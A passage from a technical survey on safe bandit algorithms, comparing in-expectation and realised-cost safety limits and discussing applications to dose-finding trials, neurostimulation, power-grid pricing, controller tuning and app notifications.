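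A probabilistic limit can refer to uncertainty about a true value or to random variation in outcomes. Safe Bayesian optimisation is a related field that searches for the best input to an unknown function without breaking a limit. Several of its methods replace a hard constraint with a probabilistic one when measurements of the constraint are noisy, according to *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026). With a noisy thermometer, that probability would express doubt about the true temperature. For patients, the relevant probability is the chance of a bad outcome, which remains even when the learner knows the mean exactly.

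### Lotteries between safe and unsafe arms

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, studied the in-expectation limit and stated explicitly that it applies to the policy, not to the arm the learner pulls. One of their test problems has four arms:

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (known to be safe) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
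| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the limit is 0.1, which is stricter than in the experiments, only arm 1 is safe on its own, and its reward is 0.1. A fair coin toss between arms 1 and 4 has a mean cost of 0.1, so it meets the in-expectation limit in every round, and its mean reward is 0.4, four times that of arm 1. But in about half of the rounds the learner plays an arm whose mean cost is twice the limit.

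In general, a lottery between a safe arm with cost c₁ and an unsafe arm with cost c₂ may choose the unsafe arm with probability up to

(τ − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁).

The limit lowers the probability of playing a very harmful arm but does not exclude the arm. With c₁ = 0 and τ = 0.1, the learner may play an arm with a mean cost of 1 in a tenth of all rounds.

The lottery raises the reward only because the arms are separate. With a convex action set, as in the running example, randomising does not raise the reward, because the learner can play the policy's average action x̄ for the same mean reward and mean cost. An average limit does not raise the reward there for the same reason.

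### The in-expectation algorithms OPLB and OPB

Pacchiano and colleagues give two reasons for relaxing the mean-cost limit. They argue that it often leads to "overly conservative" strategies, and that a learner with more freedom can earn more reward. They also argue that with separate arms, a learner cannot explore at all under this limit, because trying a new arm may break it.

When the limit applies to a policy's mean cost, the learner can explore an unknown arm by randomising between it and a safe arm whose mean cost is below the limit. Suppose all mean costs lie between 0 and 1, the safe arm has mean cost 0 and the limit is 0.2. The learner can play a completely unknown arm with probability 0.2 and the safe arm otherwise, because the policy's mean cost is at most 0.2 even if the unknown arm's mean cost is 1.

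Their algorithm for linear bandits is OPLB, short for optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit. In each round it does the following.

1. It estimates θ and μ by least squares and builds a confidence set for each.
2. It finds the policies whose average action x̄ has a cost of at most τ under every cost parameter in the confidence set. The policy that always plays the known safe action x₀ is one of them, so there is always at least one.
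3. Among these policies, it chooses the one with the highest optimistic reward, ⟨x̄, θ̂_t⟩ + α_r β_t w_t(x̄).
4. It draws an action from the chosen policy, plays it, and adds the observed reward and cost to its data.

The factor α_r makes the learner more optimistic than ordinary UCB. This compensates for the possibility that the best policy has not yet passed the cost check in step 2. With mean rewards and costs between 0 and 1, Pacchiano and colleagues set α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) and prove a regret of order

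(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T,

up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm LC-LUCB, which obeys the mean-cost limit, has a bound of the same order. Random draws introduce an additional error in OPLB, because the learner evaluates the average action but collects data from the action it drew. These differences largely cancel over many rounds and do not change the order of the bound.

OPLB has to optimise over all probability distributions on the action set, which can be intractable. The problem is much easier with K separate arms. OPB, the algorithm for this case, computes upper bounds on each arm's mean reward and mean cost. It then chooses the arm probabilities that maximise the average reward bound while keeping the average cost bound at or below τ.

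This is a linear program with two constraints, one on cost and one requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, so it has a solution that uses at most two arms. The learner can find it by checking every arm and every pair of arms. The regret of OPB grows like √(KT), compared with K√T from treating the arms as a linear bandit with K features and applying the OPLB bound.

### What the relaxation gives up

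Chen and colleagues object that an in-expectation limit protects individual rounds hardly better than a limit on the long-run average. In their two-arm example from the previous section, the best policy plays the harmful arm with probability τ in every round, so over many rounds it plays that arm about as often as under an average limit.

They also tested OPB in a simulation. Four arms had mean rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, each with a mean cost equal to its reward, and the limit was 0.5. A learner can earn an average of 0.5 per round by always playing the third arm, which is safe, or by tossing a coin between the second and the fourth, which is unsafe because the fourth arm's mean cost exceeds the limit. The two policies are equally good under the in-expectation limit. OPB settled on one or the other essentially at random, so the average number of unsafe plays grew in proportion to the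 number of rounds.

If the third arm's reward is raised to 0.6, as in the previous section, that arm is the only optimal choice under either limit. OPB still played the unsafe arm thousands of times in that case because it was exploring combinations of arms as well as single arms.

In a trial, a lottery gives all patients the same chance of receiving the harmful treatment, but only some receive it. This may be acceptable when the harm is a minor annoyance, such as an unwanted notification, but it is hard to defend when the harm is organ damage. Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge that an in-expectation constraint is sometimes not sufficient for safety, and their later paper adds the mean-cost limit for such problems.

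### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

When the noise has the same size R for every action, a learner can meet a realised-cost limit by obeying a stricter mean-cost limit. If the tails of the noise are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, the probability that the noise exceeds R√(2 log(1/δ)) is at most δ. It is therefore enough that

⟨x, μ⟩ ≤ τ − R√(2 log(1/δ)).

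For δ = 0.01, the subtracted term is about 3.03R. In the running example with R = 0.02, the limit on the mean drops from 0.11 to about 0.049, and the best reward drops from 0.457 to 0.358. With R = 0.1, the stricter limit would be negative and even the zero action would fail it. Replacing the bound with an exact calculation would not help, because with normal noise of that size the observed cost of the zero action exceeds 0.11 about 14 per cent of the time.

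Dragazis and Pacchiano consider a different case, in which the size of the noise depends on the action. A faster robot movement, for example, may end in a wider range of positions because of friction and sensor noise. In their model, a patient with feature vector X_t arrives in round t, and the learner chooses a dose a_t between 0 and 1. The reward and the cost are

R_t = g(a_t) · (⟨X_t, θ⟩ + reward noise),

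C_t = g(a_t) · (⟨X_t, μ⟩ + cost noise).

The response curve g is known and increases from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. In the earlier notation, the action is the vector g(a_t)X_t. Unlike in the standard model, g also multiplies the noise, so a higher dose makes the cost both higher on average and more variable.

Let κ₂ be the bound on the size of the cost noise before scaling, in the same sense as R above. The realised cost exceeds τ only if the noise exceeds τ/g(a_t) − ⟨X_t, μ⟩, and the tail bound then gives a sufficient condition for a safe dose:

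g(a_t) · (⟨X_t, μ⟩ + κ₂√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

A mean-cost limit would be the same formula without the κ₂ term. The table shows the effect of this term for one patient with ⟨X_t, μ⟩ = 0.5, when τ = 0.2 and the noise is normal with standard deviation κ₂ = 0.1.

| Limit | Largest g(a) | Mean cost | Share of costs above 0.2 | Mean reward compared with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% | 100% |
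| Realised cost, δ = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 1.6% | 70% |
| Realised cost, δ = 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12% | 62% |
| Realised cost, δ = 0.000001 | 0.19 | 0.10 | less than 1 in 10 million | 49% |

The actual violation rates are well below δ because the bound must hold for every noise distribution with sufficiently light tails. If the noise were known to be normal, the learner could use exact quantiles and give somewhat higher doses.

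### High Probability Constrained UCB

Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm, High Probability Constrained UCB, starts with a dose that is safe for any parameters of the assumed size. If S bounds the length of μ and L bounds the length of the patients' feature vectors, the mean cost at full dose is at most SL. Substituting SL for ⟨X_t, μ⟩ in the safety condition gives the first dose.

From then on, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

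1. It divides each past reward and cost by g of the dose, which gives ordinary linear observations such as C_s/g(a_s) = ⟨X_s, μ⟩ + noise. It ignores rounds with a dose of zero, because they contain no information.
2. It fits θ and μ by least squares and computes upper bounds on ⟨X_t, θ⟩ and ⟨X_t, μ⟩ for the current patient.
3. It puts the upper bound on ⟨X_t, μ⟩ into the safety condition and solves for the largest dose.
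4. It gives that dose if the upper bound on ⟨X_t, θ⟩ is at least zero, and no dose otherwise.

Caution about μ makes the dose too low, but only by a limited amount. Let B be the true value of the bracket in the safety condition and B̃ the learner's overestimate. When neither allows the full dose, both are at least τ, and the resulting loss in g is

τ/B − τ/B̃ = τ(B̃ − B)/(BB̃) ≤ (B̃ − B)/τ.

The overestimate B̃ − B is at most twice the width of the confidence interval for the patient's cost. The sum of these widths grows slowly over the run, as in an ordinary linear bandit, so the regret is of order (1 + SL/τ) · d√T, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the best possible dependence on d and T.

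The regret bound does not depend on δ, but a small δ still lowers the reward. Regret is measured against the best dose under the same safety condition, so it does not include the drop in reward from 100 to 62 per cent in the table.

Dragazis and Pacchiano note that, unlike earlier methods, theirs does not need a known safe action. However, their model already includes one, since a dose of zero has no cost and no noise. The noise also scales with the dose, which makes learning unusually easy because, after division by g, a tiny dose is as informative as a full one. If part of the noise came from a measuring device and did not shrink with the dose, dividing by a small g would amplify it.

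### Two different error probabilities

Dragazis and Pacchiano's guarantee has two error probabilities. One, δ′, is the chance that a confidence set is wrong. The other, δ, is the chance that noise pushes the realised cost above the limit even though the dose satisfies the safety condition.

The first risk applies to the whole run. With probability at least 1 − 3δ′, the confidence sets for reward and cost are correct in all rounds, and every dose the algorithm certifies is in the true safe set. If the sets are wrong, the same error can affect many rounds.

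The noise risk recurs in every round, and more data does not remove it. With a failure probability of 0.01 per round, a run of 10,000 rounds will almost certainly contain violations if the failures are independent. To keep the chance of any noise violation over the run below 1 per cent, it is enough to set δ = 0.01/10,000 = 0.000001. The added term then grows from about 3.03κ₂ to 5.26κ₂. For the patient in the table, this lowers the reward from 62 to 49 per cent of what the mean-cost limit allows. Whether that reduction is acceptable depends on how serious a violation is, for example whether it causes a day of nausea or a death.

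### The 2026 experiments

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with a baseline that limits only the expected cost. Their table covers ten limits, from 0.1 to 1.0. The share of rounds with a realised cost above the limit was 0.02 per cent for their algorithm at every limit. For the baseline it fell from 23.9 per cent at τ = 0.1 to 13.2 per cent at τ = 1.0. (The accompanying text gives the baseline's range as 12 to 23 per cent, which does not quite match.)

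The table's data are unlabelled but almost certainly come from the paper's synthetic experiments. These used several limits, random parameters and patients with 5 or 10 features, and ran for 10,000 rounds with five random seeds. Over 10,000 rounds, a rate of 0.02 per cent is two violations, while the baseline would have about 1,300 to 2,400.

The baseline stays below the simple example's 50 per cent partly because about half of the synthetic patients have a negative mean cost. For these patients, the limit on the mean allows a full dose, and only large noise can push the cost above τ.

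This result confirms that a limit on the mean does not control individual outcomes. It does not show which algorithm is better overall, because the baseline was solving an easier problem, and Dragazis and Pacchiano consider a direct comparison not entirely appropriate. They also do not report how much less reward their algorithm obtained than the baseline. Their regret plots compare their algorithm with a variant that plays the initial safe dose in a fixed share of rounds. When that share was one half, the variant had similar regret and needed less computation.

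In a separate experiment, Dragazis and Pacchiano used NASA measurements of ageing lithium-ion batteries, with electric current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. To describe the situation in each round, they passed the records of the previous five time steps to the language model Gemma, which turned them into a vector of 2,048 numbers.

For the battery test, the researchers fitted linear reward and cost parameters to about half of the data, roughly 100,000 samples, treated them as the truth, and ran the algorithm on the rest. The inputs were therefore realistic, but the test could not show whether a linear model describes battery temperature well enough to keep it below a limit. They reported only regret for this test, at limits of 0.1 and 0.2, so the low violation rate in the table is not evidence about batteries.

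### What the learner must know in advance

Guaranteeing that each realised cost stays within the limit requires more prior knowledge than guaranteeing the same for the mean cost in the same model. Dragazis and Pacchiano assume that the learner knows bounds on the lengths of the parameters and feature vectors, the exact response curve g, and a valid noise bound κ₂. They suggest estimating the response curve from earlier population studies.

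An error in g that multiplies the response by the same factor at every dose does little harm, because the regression absorbs it into θ and μ. An error in the shape of g is more serious. If the true curve rises faster at high doses than the assumed one, safety data from low doses will make higher doses look safer than they are.

The noise bound κ₂ also matters for limits on the mean, because it determines the size of the confidence sets. A bound that is too low makes the learner overconfident, but the sets still shrink as data accumulate. When the limit applies to the realised cost, κ₂ also sets the distance from the limit that the learner must always keep. If the true standard deviation is twice κ₂ and δ = 0.01, that distance covers only about 1.5 standard deviations, and roughly 6 per cent of normally distributed outcomes exceed the limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano point out that the learner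 can replace an unknown κ₂ with a valid upper estimate from data.

No finite κ₂ is valid if the tails of the noise are too heavy. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) tested noise that grew with the action and followed a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. Under this noise, standard safety bounds could lead to violations. The paper's method derives its bounds from simulated noise scenarios and stayed safe by exploring more cautiously, but it needs a noise model to generate them.

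## Where an unsafe trial is costly: medicine, power grids, machines and online services

How strict a safety limit should be depends on what happens when an action exceeds it. Papers on safe bandits often mention drug dosing, power grids, robots or app notifications, but the evidence behind these examples is uneven. Researchers have tried safe exploration on patients with spinal cord injuries and on a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Those experiments used safe Bayesian optimisation, which does not assume that costs are linear, so they show that cautious exploration can work in practice but do not test the linear algorithms. The dose-finding studies described below are simulations, and the papers that mention grid pricing and notifications use them as motivation.

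### When an average limit is not enough

A per-round limit reduces reward, so it needs a justification. One useful check is how the harm from a round, h(c), grows with its cost c. We can apply this check to two runs from the earlier comparison that have the same average cost: 100 rounds at 0.5, and 50 rounds at 0 followed by 50 at 1.

| Harm from one round | Total harm, even run | Total harm, uneven run |
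|---|---|---|
| h(c) = c | 50 | 50 |
| h(c) = c² | 25 | 50 |
| h(c) = max(0, c − 0.5) | 0 | 25 |

If harm is proportional to cost and one party bears all of it, only the total cost matters, so a limit on the average cost per round is enough. If harm grows faster than cost, or begins only above a threshold, a run with uneven costs does more harm than an even run with the same total, and a limit on the average does not prevent uneven runs.

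For the reasons given earlier, harm to different people and lasting damage also justify a per-round limit, even if harm is proportional to cost.

The learner also needs a default action whose cost is strictly below the limit, and it must observe each action's cost in time to use it when choosing the next. Some of the applications below only partly meet these conditions.

### How doctors already raise doses cautiously

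A phase I trial is the first test of a drug in humans. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, describe the usual set-up in cancer research. Physicians use preliminary experiments to select 3 to 10 dose levels, then record whether each patient has a harmful side effect. The mean cost of dose k is its toxicity probability p_k. The trial's target for this probability, τ, is typically between 0.2 and 0.35.

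With traditional chemotherapy, doctors assume that a more toxic dose is also more effective. They therefore look for the maximum tolerated dose, the dose whose toxicity probability is closest to a target τ, and need to measure only toxicity to find it.

The best-known procedure is the "3+3" design:

1. Three patients receive the lowest dose.
2. If none of them has a toxic reaction, three new patients receive the next dose up.
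3. If one of them does, three more patients receive the same dose. The doctors move up only if fewer than two of these six patients have a reaction.
4. Otherwise they stop and recommend the previous dose, or no dose if they are still at the lowest one.

Under these rules, a dose with toxicity probability p passes with probability

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² · (1 − p)³.

If a dose is toxic to each patient with probability p, the design passes it 91 per cent of the time for p = 0.10, 49 per cent for p = 0.30 and 23 per cent for p = 0.45. The design often stops too early and sometimes passes a dose that is much too toxic. But no more than six patients receive any one dose, which limits the harm from a mistake.

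The continual reassessment method (CRM) instead fits a model of toxicity to all the data so far, then gives the next patients the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to τ. CRM, 3+3 and their variants remain the standard adaptive designs in practice, according to *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

Neither design certifies a dose as safe in the sense of a safe bandit, and small trials make this difficult. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a dose's toxicity probability is below 0.30 requires at least nine patients, even if none has a toxic reaction (0.7⁹ is about 0.04). At nine patients per dose, a 36-patient trial could certify at most four doses. This evidence also arrives only after patients have taken the dose, so certifying a higher dose in advance requires a model that connects the doses.

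A ceiling on p_k limits the mean cost, so a dose at a ceiling of 0.30 still harms three patients in ten on average. For a yes-or-no outcome, the realised-cost limit of the previous section also caps the mean, because it requires p_k to be at most δ. Cancer trials can justify a high ceiling because, as Shen and colleagues note, participants have often exhausted all other treatments.

### Bandit designs in simulated dose-finding trials

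Aziz and colleagues adapted Thompson sampling to this problem. They give each dose an "effective dose" u_k and assume that

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁u_k)),

with two unknown parameters, β₀ and β₁. A reaction at one dose therefore changes the estimates for all the others. For each draw of the two parameters, the learner gives the dose that would be the maximum tolerated dose if the draw were correct.

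Because the draw is random, it can select very high doses. The researchers consider this ethically unacceptable in early trials, so they also tested two restricted versions. TS(ε) rejects a draw if the estimated toxicity of the chosen dose is more than ε away from that of the dose CRM would choose. TS_A selects only from the doses already given and the next one up. It also excludes a dose once the estimated probability that it is more toxic than the maximum tolerated dose exceeds 80 per cent.

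Each simulated trial tested six doses on 36 patients, treated in groups of three. Every design had a start-up phase that began at the lowest dose and moved up until the first toxic reaction. The table shows results for one scenario, averaged over 2,000 trials. The true toxicity probabilities in this scenario were 0.05, 0.12, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, and the target was 0.30, so the last two doses were too toxic.

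| Design | Patients given a dose above the target, out of 36 | Trials that recommended the right dose |
|---|---|---|
| CRM | 10.3 (28.6%) | 53.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 12.0 (33.2%) | 47.2% |
| TS(0.05) | 9.4 (26.0%) | 51.5% |
| TS_A | 5.7 (15.7%) | 44.3% |

TS_A nearly halved the number of overdosed patients compared with CRM, but it found the right dose less often. A wrong recommendation matters because later trials will give that dose to many more people. In another scenario, though, TS_A cut the share of patients dosed above the target from 44 to 30 per cent and was also slightly more likely than CRM to recommend the right dose. It recommended the right dose more often than CRM in five of the nine scenarios.

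Overdosing almost six patients out of 36 is still far from guaranteeing safety in every round. The 80 per cent rule explains part of the gap, because it allows a dose until there is strong evidence that it is unsafe, whereas a safe bandit needs strong evidence that a dose is safe before using it.

Aziz and colleagues also simulated 60-patient trials of drugs whose benefit levels off at higher doses. The aim is to find the lowest dose with the greatest benefit among those whose toxicity probability is at most 0.35. This is closer to the safe bandit problem because benefit and toxicity are separate quantities. TS_A gave fewer patients doses above this limit than MTA-RA, an existing design for such drugs. However, it excluded a dose only when the estimated probability that the dose's toxicity exceeded the limit was above 90 per cent.

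Simulations are more informative than regret bounds for trials this small. For two features, yes-or-no outcomes, vectors of length at most 1 and an error probability of 0.05, the standard bound for linear UCB after 36 rounds is about 116, but the largest possible loss is 36, one unit per patient.

*Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2022) combines bandit methods with two trial designs, called BOIN and keyboard, and evaluates them in six simulated scenarios.

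### Why a ceiling on average toxicity protects few patients

Shen and colleagues add an explicit safety constraint to dose-finding. Their algorithm, SEEDA (Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation), is designed to maximise the number of patients treated effectively while keeping the trial's average toxicity at or below τ with high probability. The limit applies to the trial as a whole, not to each patient.

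The algorithm first gives every dose once, including the highest. It then estimates a single toxicity parameter a in the model

p_k = b_k^a,

where b_k is a known number between 0 and 1 for each dose. A dose stays available if b_k^(â + α) ≤ τ, where â is the estimate of a, and α > 0 allows for estimation error. Since b_k is below 1, a larger exponent makes the toxicity look lower. With b_k = 0.45, â = 1 and α = 0.5, the estimated toxicity is 0.45, but the value in the test is 0.30, so the dose passes under a ceiling of 0.35.

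SEEDA is therefore optimistic about safety, like the knapsack algorithm described earlier. Its analysis shows that safe doses are likely to remain available and that the algorithm eventually excludes unsafe ones. The bound on the expected number of patients who receive doses above the ceiling does not grow with the trial's length, but it is not zero.

The main simulation used 300 groups of three patients, far more than most phase I trials, and was repeated 1,000 times. The six doses had toxicity probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, and the ceiling was 0.35. The average toxicities in the table are calculated from the reported share of patients on each dose.

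| Design | Patients on doses above the ceiling | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| SEEDA | 17.2% | 0.20 |
| SEEDA-Plateau | 15.9% | 0.20 |
| Thompson sampling with unrelated doses | 45.9% | 0.32 |
| CRM | 63.0% | 0.36 |

SEEDA-Plateau is a variant that assumes the benefit levels off at higher doses. Ordinary Thompson sampling ignores the ceiling and gave almost half of the patients a dose above it, yet its average toxicity of 0.32 would satisfy the limit. The mild doses that other patients received lower the average but don't help those who were given too much. SEEDA did much better, but it still gave 17.2 per cent of the 900 patients, about 155 people, a dose above the ceiling.

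CRM did poorly for a different reason. It selects the dose whose toxicity is closest to 0.35, which makes 0.35 a target rather than a maximum. Because 0.45 is closer to 0.35 than 0.20 is, this rule steered CRM towards a dose above the ceiling.

In two further tests, Shen and colleagues fitted the benefit curves to real datasets but simulated toxicity because the data did not include it. SEEDA gave each of the two unsafe doses to 0.33 per cent of patients, or one group in 300, which matches the compulsory first trial of every dose. In one test, the highest dose had a toxicity probability of 0.95, so nearly every patient in the first group to receive it would have had a harmful reaction. A per-patient limit would rule out that first trial.

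None of these studies gave a drug to a patient, and the newest dosing algorithm described above, by Dragazis and Pacchiano, has not yet been tested clinically. They used battery data because large medical datasets with detailed patient information are hard to obtain, and they leave a thorough clinical study to future work.

### Safe exploration with real patients: spinal cord stimulation

Electrodes implanted near the spinal cord can help people with paralysis regain some movement. Each action is a set of stimulation settings, such as which electrodes to activate and how strongly. The reward is better muscle control, and the safety limit applies to pain or unwanted movement. Clinicians already know some settings that the patient tolerates, so the learner can start safely with those.

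*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) tested its algorithm, StageOpt, with one tetraplegic patient over 10 weeks to improve the patient's grip. StageOpt chose stimulation patterns for an array of 32 electrodes, and the researchers tested a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each pattern. The algorithm first expands the set of patterns it considers safe, then searches that set for the best one.

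StageOpt chose no unsafe patterns in 564 trials. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the entire safe region, and after about 400 it was finding patterns that worked better than their best choice. If the trials were independent and equally risky, zero failures in 564 would rule out a failure rate above about 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But they all involved one patient, and the algorithm was designed to move outward from familiar patterns, so the result is weak evidence of safety for other patients.

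Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, worked with a paraplegic patient who had an implanted array of 16 electrode contacts. They aimed to activate a chosen leg muscle with as little effect as possible on the others. They started with 132 settings based on clinical experience and ran 504 further trials in a month. Control improved for seven of eight target muscles. The algorithm, HDSafeBO, recommended three settings that the team rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, though none caused pain or physical damage.

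Three unsafe settings in several hundred trials is a low rate, but the algorithm's guarantee does not explain it. HDSafeBO predicts a safety score for each setting, with mean m and standard deviation σ, where a score below zero is unsafe. It considers a setting acceptable if

m + βσ ≥ 0,

and chooses β according to the required probability of safety. For a probability of 95 per cent, β is about −1.64, which makes the rule pessimistic. For 40 per cent, it is about +0.25, and the rule accepts some settings whose predicted score is negative. Wei and colleagues favour the optimistic form because strict rules can prevent progress when there are many parameters. That form guarantees safety only with a probability below one half.

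The rate was more likely low because clinical knowledge had already restricted the settings. The researchers warn that the algorithm could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. In a simulation with 1,000 parameters, about 19 per cent of HDSafeBO's samples were unsafe, compared with 22 to 23 per cent for the other methods. They also tried SafeOpt, an earlier and stricter algorithm, but it could not expand beyond its starting points.

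In these experiments the same patient bears the harm in every trial, so the argument about spreading risk between people does not apply. Each trial still needs a safety limit because harm can increase sharply with current. For brain stimulation, *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place is enough to start a seizure, and that safe limits differ between patients. In its simulations, standard Bayesian optimisation also sampled the edges of the parameter range too often when treatment effects were small. The edges include the strongest currents, so oversampling them can also be a safety problem.

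Some methods that tune stimulation automatically do not learn a safety limit. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, an algorithm adjusted the current for six rats after every task, using a model of reaction time alone, and found a helpful level for each rat. Fixing the range of currents in advance can keep such a search safe, but the range must be safe for the most sensitive subject.

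### Power grids: linear limits and uncertain customers

An electricity supplier can influence demand by changing prices, for example by offering a midday discount to encourage customers to use solar power that would otherwise be wasted. The reward is the extra demand, and the safety limit applies to the added load on power lines. Amani and colleagues use this kind of pricing to motivate safe linear bandits, because the grid must stay within its operating limits however customers respond.

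These limits are roughly linear for physical reasons. The power that flows through a high-voltage line is approximately

P = (V₁V₂ / X) · sin φ,

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its ends, X is its reactance (its opposition to alternating current), and φ is the difference in phase between the ends. For small angles, sin φ is close to φ. The error is about 0.5 per cent at 10 degrees and 5 per cent at 30 degrees. With this approximation and nearly constant voltages, the flow on each line is a weighted sum of the demands at different places. Engineers can calculate the weights from the layout of the network.

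Voltage limits have a similar form. The voltage drop along a short line is about (rP + XQ)/V, where r is the line's resistance, X its reactance, V the voltage, and P and Q the active and reactive power it carries. Since V must stay close to its normal value, we can treat it as constant, which makes the drop linear in P and Q.

Suppose a line has 2 megawatts of spare capacity. It carries all the power for one neighbourhood and 40 per cent of the power for a second, which has another connection. A discount of one penny per unit of electricity raises demand by 0.5 megawatts in the first neighbourhood and 0.25 in the second. With discounts of x₁ and x₂ pence, the limit is

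0.5x₁ + 0.4 · 0.25x₂ ≤ 2.

Keeping prices unchanged is the known safe action. A discount of 3 pence in both neighbourhoods adds 1.8 megawatts to the line, while 4 pence adds 2.4 and overloads it. If discounts cannot exceed 5 pence, the best safe choice is 3 pence in the first neighbourhood and 5 in the second, which uses all the spare capacity.

The engineers know the 40 per cent share, but the supplier has to learn how customers respond. If it sees only the total increase in demand, its problem fits the known-matrix model of Amani and colleagues, up to a sign. If it also measures the load on the line, it can use the model with measured costs.

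Customers' behaviour is probably less linear than the physics. People may ignore a discount of one penny but start charging their cars when it reaches four pence. Data from small discounts would then make large ones look safer than they are. Spare capacity also changes with the weather and the time of day, so the limit varies from round to round.

An overload can damage equipment or cut off customers who never accepted the discount. This justifies a limit in every round, but the length of a round matters. Lines take several minutes to heat up, so limiting the average load over a short period may be enough to prevent overheating, but limiting the monthly average would not be. A cap on yearly emissions or spending is a budget, which limits the total over the year rather than the amount in each round.

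Amani and colleagues say their model abstracts the complications of such systems. They also note that the number of interactions with users is limited. A supplier that announces one price a day gets 365 rounds a year, so it cannot rely on guarantees that become useful only after tens of thousands of rounds.

Mobile networks pose a similar problem. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses safe search to choose their settings, starting from a set of configurations known to be safe. If that initial set is poor and the search is very cautious, it may never leave the surrounding region and will find only the best configuration there.

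### Tuning robots and aircraft

A controller is the program that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors. It usually has a few adjustable numbers, called gains, which engineers traditionally tune by trial and error. In automatic tuning, an action is a choice of gains, and a round is a test run with those gains. The reward is how well the machine performs, and the cost reflects how close it comes to going out of control.

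*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware with Bayesian optimisation. It traces the first such application in robotics to 2007, when researchers optimised a robot's gait. The review covers ordinary tuning as well as safe methods, so not all 110 studies are evidence for safe exploration. Google's Vizier service, which uses Bayesian optimisation, has tuned parameters for more than 70 million problems, but not all of those are evidence for safe exploration either.

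In a well-known experiment, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*) started with a quadrotor controller that flew safely but performed poorly. The SafeOpt algorithm then tried new controller gains only if it predicted with high probability that performance would stay above a safe threshold. In flight experiments, it tuned the controller quickly and safely without human intervention.

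In this experiment, the same performance measure defined both the goal and safety, so the limit was a floor on the reward. Like the reward floors described earlier, it does not conflict with the goal. The floor protects the aircraft only if performance declines before control fails, so it would not help with a controller that tracks its course perfectly until it suddenly becomes unstable.

Controller tuning also shows why a linear cost can be too simple. A quadrotor may drift if a gain is too low and oscillate if it is too high, so the cost rises in both directions, which a linear function of the gain cannot represent. Adding the square of the gain as a second feature would help, but the learner would still have to assume that the cost is quadratic in the gain.

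Engineers can reduce the risk before learning begins by restricting the range of gains. In a tutorial example, Stenger and colleagues balance a pole on a moving cart, using 30-second tests to tune one of the controller's four gains between −10 and −2. Engineers can also use a model of the machine to choose the starting controller or rule out gains that would leave too little stability.

Whether a machine needs a per-round limit depends mainly on its surroundings. A small robot that falls onto a padded floor loses some time, and its owner can decide how many falls are acceptable. Wei and colleagues distinguish methods that allow a fixed budget of violations from stricter methods, and from constrained optimisation, which requires only the final answer to be safe. A violation budget or constrained optimisation is reasonable for the small robot. A heavy robot next to a worker, or an expensive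 aircraft without a spare, needs a safety limit on every test.

### Notifications, recommendations and advertising

A per-round limit can be the wrong kind of protection for app notifications. Pacchiano and colleagues describe a company that wants to send notifications encouraging customers to use its app. The limit applies to the probability that a customer gets tired of the messages and opts out. The company's current notification strategy can serve as the known safe action, since the company already has data on its engagement and opt-outs.

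Suppose an app sends one message a day, and the limit on the opt-out probability is 0.5 per cent per message. If every message is right at the limit, a customer stays for a year with probability 0.995³⁶⁵, or about 16 per cent. The company would obey the limit every day and still lose 84 per cent of its audience. Even at 0.1 per cent per message, it would lose 31 per cent. Because these small risks accumulate, a limit on total opt-outs, or on the number of messages per customer, fits the problem better.

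An average limit also does little harm here. A single unwanted message is a minor annoyance, and customers who turn off notifications can usually turn them on again, although many may not bother. If the company sends a risky message to a few people to learn how they react, it can make up for the lost engagement elsewhere.

The harm from a recommendation is less visible. In another example from Pacchiano and colleagues, a customer is very likely to click on an item, but seeing it reduces the time they spend watching or the chance that they return. The click is immediate, whereas a decline in visits may take weeks to appear. If the company measures returns after 30 days and makes one decision a day, it will have made 30 decisions before it receives the first cost signal. The standard model assumes that each cost signal arrives before the next decision.

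For most recommendations, the company bears much of this loss and can average it over many users. A per-round limit makes more sense when one recommendation can seriously harm the person who receives it, for example when the company shows a gambling offer to someone with an addiction.

Advertising often combines both types of limit. A budget limits an advertiser's total spending, while rules against harmful or misleading advertisements apply to each advertisement. But if the company already knows which advertisements break the rules, it can remove them and has no safety limit to learn.

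### Comparison of the applications

| Application | Action and known safe default | Reward and cost | Who bears the harm, and can it be undone? | Limit that fits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-finding | Dose level; the lowest dose, presumed safe from preliminary tests | Benefit; harmful side effects | A different patient each time; often not | Toxicity ceiling for each patient | 3+3 and CRM in clinical use; bandit designs in simulations |
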